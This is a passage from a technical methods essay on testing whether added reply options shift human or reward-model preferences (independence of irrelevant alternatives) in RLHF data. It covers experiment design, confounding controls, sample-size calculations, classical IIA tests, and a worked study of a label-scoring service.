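3. *Does the reward model score the added option as people would?* Compare its predicted log-odds of C over A with people's choices in the check pairs.

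Suppose people prefer A to B by 3 to 1, prefer A to C by 3 to 1, and split evenly between B and C, but the reward model wrongly scores C as high as A.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast from the reward model | 43% | 14% | 43% |
| Forecast from people's pairwise choices | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Actual choices from the large menu | 70% | 15% | 15% |

The log-odds of A over B rise by 0.44, so the odds change even though the ranking stays the same. The forecast from people's pairwise comparisons misplaces 10% of choices, and the reward model's forecast misplaces 28%. Most of the reward model's error therefore comes from its score for C, which is 1.10 too high relative to A. A more flexible model of how choices depend on the menu would not correct that score.

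The average prediction loss would not show much of this. Near even odds, ignoring a log-odds shift of 0.10 raises the loss by only about 0.001, compared with a loss of 0.69 for guessing. Bakshi and colleagues had this problem when they tested corrections for related chatbots. At typical gaps between those models, correcting a 10% error in the log-odds would lower the loss by about 0.0003 per vote, too little for their test to detect.

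### Which options to add

Different theories predict different shifts, so the developer should add several kinds of reply. The table gives the predicted shift in the log-odds of A over B.

| Added reply C | Constant odds (IIA) | Substitution | Context effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy of B, equally good | 0 | Between 0 and +0.69 | No clear prediction |
| Inferior version of B | 0 | Slightly above 0 | Below 0, and B's share may rise |
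| Unrelated to A and B | 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| New and better than both | 0 | Above 0 if C resembles B, below 0 if it resembles A | Depends on what C reveals about A and B |

C, an inferior version of B, works as a decoy only if readers can see that B is better. The check pairs test this by comparing B with C directly. Readers who can see the difference should choose B nearly every time. The new and better reply matters most for training, because a policy that learns to write such replies will write them often. It is also the hardest test for a reward model trained only on A and B.

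For allocations, the added option can be a new use or a larger budget. If people divide an assistant's time among tasks, the counterpart of IIA is that a new task takes time from the old ones in proportion to the time each had. A new task that can replace an old one, or make it more valuable, changes those proportions. A larger budget shows whether people already had enough of the old tasks. Adding a chance to take from another person needs a separate test, because that option changed how much people gave in dictator games.

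### Controls

Unless menus are assigned at random, people's tastes can affect which menu they see. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson, 2021) illustrates this with people choosing a pet. A quarter are cat people, who pick a dog 25% of the time, and the rest are dog people, who pick one 75% of the time. Nobody picks a fish. Cat people see a menu with only a cat and a dog 75% of the time, and one that also includes a fish 25% of the time. For dog people, these proportions are reversed. The dog's share is then 50% on the small menu and 70% on the large one, as if adding the fish made dogs more appealing. With random menus, it would be 62.5% on both.

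The same problem may explain some published context effects. In two surveys of how San Francisco residents travel, Tomlinson and colleagues found significant context effects until they accounted for differences between travelers, but the effects remained in hotel bookings. Records from a chatbot that tailors its suggestions to each user carry the same risk. When menus can't be randomized, *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) provides upper and lower limits on how often people would choose each option, even for menus that never appear in the data. The method needs a record of how often each menu appeared, and assumes that people choose rationally.

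To balance the effects of position, every order of the replies should appear equally often, which means two orders for a pair and six for a menu of three. Even then, careless clicks can look like a context effect. Suppose 10% of choices are random and the rest follow IIA exactly, with A beating B by 3 to 1. If C is added and takes 80% of the careful choices, the observed log-odds of A over B fall from 0.97 to 0.77. To check for this, the developer can add a comparison menu in which an unrelated reply of the same strength replaces C, as Bakshi and colleagues did with language-model judges.

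To measure how much choices vary by chance, some participants should see the same menu again after a delay. If 10% of them switch between A and B on an identical menu, a 10% switching rate on the large menu is no evidence that adding C had any effect. Inconsistency can be substantial. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied two RLHF data sets and found that removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts. Participants have to choose again, because asking them to confirm an earlier choice would miss much of the noise. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators failed to notice when researchers swapped their preferences.

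The analysis should compare odds within each prompt as well as across all prompts, because pooling prompts can produce a shift in the odds that no single prompt shows. Pooling people with different tastes can have the same effect, even with random assignment. The developer can use each person's choices on other prompts to group people with similar tastes, then look for the shift within each group. *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* (2025) found that people's judgments of which items are most alike violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), and provides a test of whether respondents can be treated as one uniform population.

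A model that predicts later choices by the people it was fitted to may not predict the choices of new people. *Model fit vs prediction performance* (2025) tests both in studies of travel and COVID-19 choices. It fits each model to choices from four fifths of the participants, then tests it on later choices by the same people and on all choices by the remaining fifth. A developer can hold out prompts in the same way to test a model on new ones.

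### How many judgments it takes

Luce made a rough calculation when he introduced IIA and concluded that a convincing test would seem to need thousands of choices, as Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, recount. A standard power calculation gives a similar answer. With *N* independent judgments on each menu, the variance of the estimated log-odds shift is approximately

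(1/*N*) × [1/*a*₂ + 1/*b*₂ + 1/*a*₃ + 1/*b*₃]

where *a*₂ and *b*₂ are the shares of A and B on the two-option menu, and *a*₃ and *b*₃ are their shares on the three-option menu. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift δ at the 5% two-sided level, the standard error can be at most δ/2.80. This gives

*N* = 7.849 × [1/*a*₂ + 1/*b*₂ + 1/*a*₃ + 1/*b*₃] / δ²

With even shares, the sum in brackets is 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 10, so detecting a shift of 0.10 takes about 7,800 independent judgments per group, where each group sees one kind of menu.

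| Comparison | Judgments per arm |
|---|---|
| Shift of 0.10, even shares | 7,800 |
| Shift of 0.20, even shares | 2,000 |
| Shift of 0.10, C takes 80% of choices | 18,800 |
| Shift of 0.10 between two menus of three, even shares | 9,400 |

If the added reply is very good, few people will choose A or B, which makes the test harder. Testing several kinds of reply also requires more judgments. If the developer tests four kinds and divides the 5% error rate among them, each arm needs about 11,200 judgments. The four large-menu arms and one shared small-menu arm then need about 56,000 in total, not counting the check pairs.

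These figures assume that judgments are independent, but judgments by the same person tend to be alike. If each participant makes *m* judgments on one kind of menu and the correlation between them is ρ, the required number of judgments is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With 20 judgments per person and a correlation of 0.05, this factor is 1.95, so the basic test needs about 15,300 judgments per arm, from 765 people.

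More judgments can't make up for too few prompts. If the true shift varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.5, a test with 1,000 prompts needs about 9,800 judgments per arm instead of 7,800. A test with 200 prompts needs over 400,000, and with 196 or fewer, no number of judgments is enough to estimate the average shift over all such prompts. Bakshi and colleagues used 200 prompts and could not distinguish the average shift within prompts from zero.

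### Testing IIA without changing the menu

Economists often have data in which everyone faced the same options. Hausman and McFadden (1981), in *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model*, proposed a test for IIA that can use such data. The analyst fits a logit model to everyone's choices, removes the people who chose a particular option, and fits the model again to those who remain. If IIA holds, the two sets of estimates should differ only by chance. The test statistic is

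*T* = *d*ᵀ [V_restricted − V_full]⁻¹ *d*

where *d* is the list of differences between the estimates and each V is the covariance matrix of one set. A large *T* is evidence against the model.

Hausman and McFadden applied the test to data on whether 1,408 households had a gas clothes dryer, an electric one or none. When they removed the households without a dryer, the estimated effect of operating cost almost tripled. *T* was 20.9. If IIA held, *T* would exceed 16.8 only 1% of the time. But they warn that the wrong choice of explanatory variables can also cause the test to reject IIA.

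A more basic problem is that nobody in such data chose from the smaller menu. A blog post by Statistical Horizons, a statistics training company, gives the example of the 1992 US presidential election, in which Ross Perot was on the ballot in every state. Removing Perot's voters leaves people who chose Clinton or Bush while Perot was still available. The test can detect a change in preferences only through variables such as age or income. Suppose three replies get 60%, 30% and 10% of choices and the analyst knows nothing else. The odds of the first over the second are 2 to 1 with or without the people who chose the third, so the test can't detect a change.

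The usual version of the test is also statistically unreliable. The test statistic *T* should never be negative, but *Testing for IIA with the Hausman-McFadden Test* (Vijverberg, 2011) surveyed 276 studies that used the test and found that 16.2% of the reported values were negative. Researchers have generally treated a negative value as support for IIA. Vijverberg attributes the problem to how analysts usually estimate the covariance matrices, which makes the standard critical values unreliable even with 100,000 observations. A corrected estimate works much better.

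Cheng and Long (2007), in *Testing for IIA in the Multinomial Logit Model*, ran simulations and concluded that tests of this kind are unsatisfactory for applied work. They note that such tests often reject IIA when the options seem distinct and fail to reject it when the options are close substitutes. Fok and Paap (2019) propose tests that use pairs of options. In simulations, one of these tests had the correct false-alarm rate and was generally better at detecting violations. Even with better tests, randomly changing the menu gives more direct evidence of what an added option does.

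### Why no test can cover every menu

Even an ideal experiment can't establish IIA for a large set of replies. With *n* options there are 2^*n* − *n* − 1 menus of two or more, and people might violate IIA differently on each. Seshadri and Ugander prove that any test that can detect every violation of a given size needs a number of choices that grows at least exponentially with *n*. Their lower bound roughly doubles with every two options added.

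The limit is much lower when the test covers fewer menus. For pairs alone, it grows only in proportion to the number of options. A developer who plans to show users four drafts can therefore test menus of four and skip larger ones. The 7,800 figure is manageable because it applies to a single specified change. A test that detects no shift when a near-copy is added therefore does not rule out a shift when a decoy is added.

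### Predicting menus held out of the data

For most purposes, the size of the forecast error matters more than whether IIA is exactly true. The developer can collect choices from many random menus, fit several models to some of the menus, and see which model best predicts choices on the rest. To judge whether that model's error is large, the developer can split the participants who saw a menu in half and use one half's choice shares to predict the other's. If that prediction misplaces 5% of choices, a forecast from earlier data is unlikely to do much better.

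A test should hold out whole menus, not just some of the choices from each menu. As *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* explains, a model that has learned a false context effect, such as the fish making dogs more popular, will still predict new choices well as long as the same kinds of people keep seeing the same menus. *Experimental Assortments for Choice Estimation and Nest Identification* (2026) compared models on 5,000 choices from 12 menus in one of the San Francisco travel data sets. A flexible Markov chain model predicted held-out choices much better than the nested logit did. Given the evidence that travelers' menus depend on their tastes, the better fit doesn't show that the model has learned how an added option would change choices.

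*The Use of Binary Choice Forests to Model and Estimate Discrete Choices* (2019) describes a stricter test, with ten simulated products and training data from a few randomly chosen menus. The true choice probabilities are known, so the researchers can measure errors on menus that were not in the training data.

Menu size needs a separate test, because a model's accuracy on menus of four options is weak evidence of its accuracy on menus of twenty. *Learning Context-Dependent Choice Functions* (2019) trained models on sets of 10 objects and tested them on sets of 3 to 20. On one benchmark, every model became less accurate as the sets grew, and the accuracy of two neural networks built to capture context dropped sharply between 14 and 15 objects. On another benchmark, one of those networks was almost equally accurate at every size.

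### The Jev study as a worked design

Rajput and colleagues used many of these controls in their October 2026 study of Jev, the hosted service that assigns probabilities to labels. They fixed their hypotheses, texts, labels and analysis code before taking any measurements, then made 299,463 calls to the service. The study tests a software model rather than people, and each text has a correct label, so the results don't measure preferences or how they change.

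One test used 2,500 texts, each with a correct label, A, and the strongest wrong label, B. It then added a third label of one of five kinds: a label from another subject, a random label from the same subject, a label similar to A, a label similar to B, or a paraphrase of B. Each set of three labels appeared in all six orders. The shift measurements used only the 647 texts for which A and B each had at least 5% of the probability, because the odds between them are hard to measure when either has almost no probability.

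*Correcting for noise.* The correction for Jev's run-to-run noise uses the difference between two runs of the same labels:

corrected squared shift = (measured shift)² − [(repeat difference with three labels)² + (repeat difference with two labels)²] / 2

Suppose adding a label has no effect, but each measured log-odds has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The squared shift then averages 0.02, which would suggest a typical shift of 0.14. The two squared repeat differences also average 0.02 each, so the correction brings the result to zero on average. In an experiment with people, a developer can split each arm into random halves and multiply the shift in one half by the shift in the other. Chance errors in the two halves are independent, so they add nothing to the product on average.

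*Adding a paraphrase.* A's average probability fell only from 65.6% to 64.0% when a paraphrase of B was added. Under IIA, an equally strong copy of B would have cut it to about 49%. The paraphrase therefore took its probability almost entirely from B, but it got about a third of their combined probability instead of the half expected under full substitution. The log-odds of A over B rose by 0.37, about half of the 0.69 expected for an exact duplicate.

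Position also mattered. The paraphrase raised the log-odds by 0.36 when it came last and by 0.57 when it came first. A design that always put the new option last would have understated its effect.

*Adding many labels.* The table shows how much the shift grew as the list got longer.

| Labels in the list | Typical shift, unrelated labels added | Typical shift, mostly related labels added |
|---|---|---|
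| 4 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 32 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| 255 | 1.02 | 0.80 |

When the added labels were unrelated, accuracy fell from 85.3% with two labels to 81.4% with 255, so a test that adds only one option can miss most of the change seen with a long list. Adding up to 128 unrelated questions to the same call changed A's average probability by less than 0.1 percentage points, so the shifts came from the list of labels rather than the length of the call.

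*Scoring each label separately.* Finally, the researchers asked Jev an independent yes/no question about each label. Adding labels then hardly changed the ratio between the scores of A and B, but Jev picked the correct label 8.7 percentage points less often. With 128 labels, its accuracy was 69.3%, compared with 84.9% when it chose from the list. Removing menu dependence can therefore remove useful information too. The loss of accuracy depends on the task, since Tripathi and colleagues found that separate scores protected language-model judges from the influence of an assertive tone.

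### What researchers have tested on human feedback

Researchers have run parts of this experiment on human feedback, but apparently not all of it. PRISM has the most suitable menus, because it drew the chatbots for each screen at random, but it has few near-copies and no deliberately inferior answers. MultiPref, another public data set, compared every possible pairing of six chatbots about 500 times, with four human ratings per comparison. Its random pairings remove one source of bias, but it has no menus of more than two answers.

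Le and colleagues tested reward models on unfamiliar preference data, but they used only pairs of options, and each dataset had different judges. Xu, Bakshi, Tripathi and their colleagues used larger menus, but language models made the choices.

No study yet seems to have randomly assigned people to choose either between two replies or from the same two plus a near-copy, a decoy or a better reply, while a frozen reward model predicts the result. Rajput and colleagues propose a human comparison on their own sets of labels, which would show whether people's odds move as Jev's do. Experiments on allocations have randomly given people extra options, but they did not test a reward model's predictions.

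### Reading the results

| Pattern | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A and B swap places as often on repeats of the small menu as on the large menu | Noise or a weak preference | Treat the replies as nearly tied, or collect more judgments |
| An unrelated reply shifts the odds as much as a near-copy does | Position, careless choices or a general effect of longer menus | Balance the order, match the strength of added replies and test longer menus |
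| A near-copy of B takes choices mainly from B overall, but not within prompts | Pooling over different prompts | Forecast each kind of prompt separately |
| A near-copy of B takes choices mainly from B within prompts too | Substitution, possibly because people's tastes differ | Merge near-copies, or fit a model with substitution to choices from larger menus |
| An inferior version of B raises B's share | An attraction effect, or new information about B | Find out which, and collect choices on the menus users will see |
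| People's pairwise choices predict the large menu, but the reward model does not | Wrong scores for the added replies | Collect comparisons of those replies and limit selection until the scores improve |
| A new use or larger budget changes the allocation in a way the old choices did not predict | Substitutes, complements, satiation or a change in what seems acceptable | Record choices at several budgets with the new use available |
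| All three measurements match the forecasts | Preferences transfer to this kind of option | Use the old data, and test again when the policy produces a new kind of reply |
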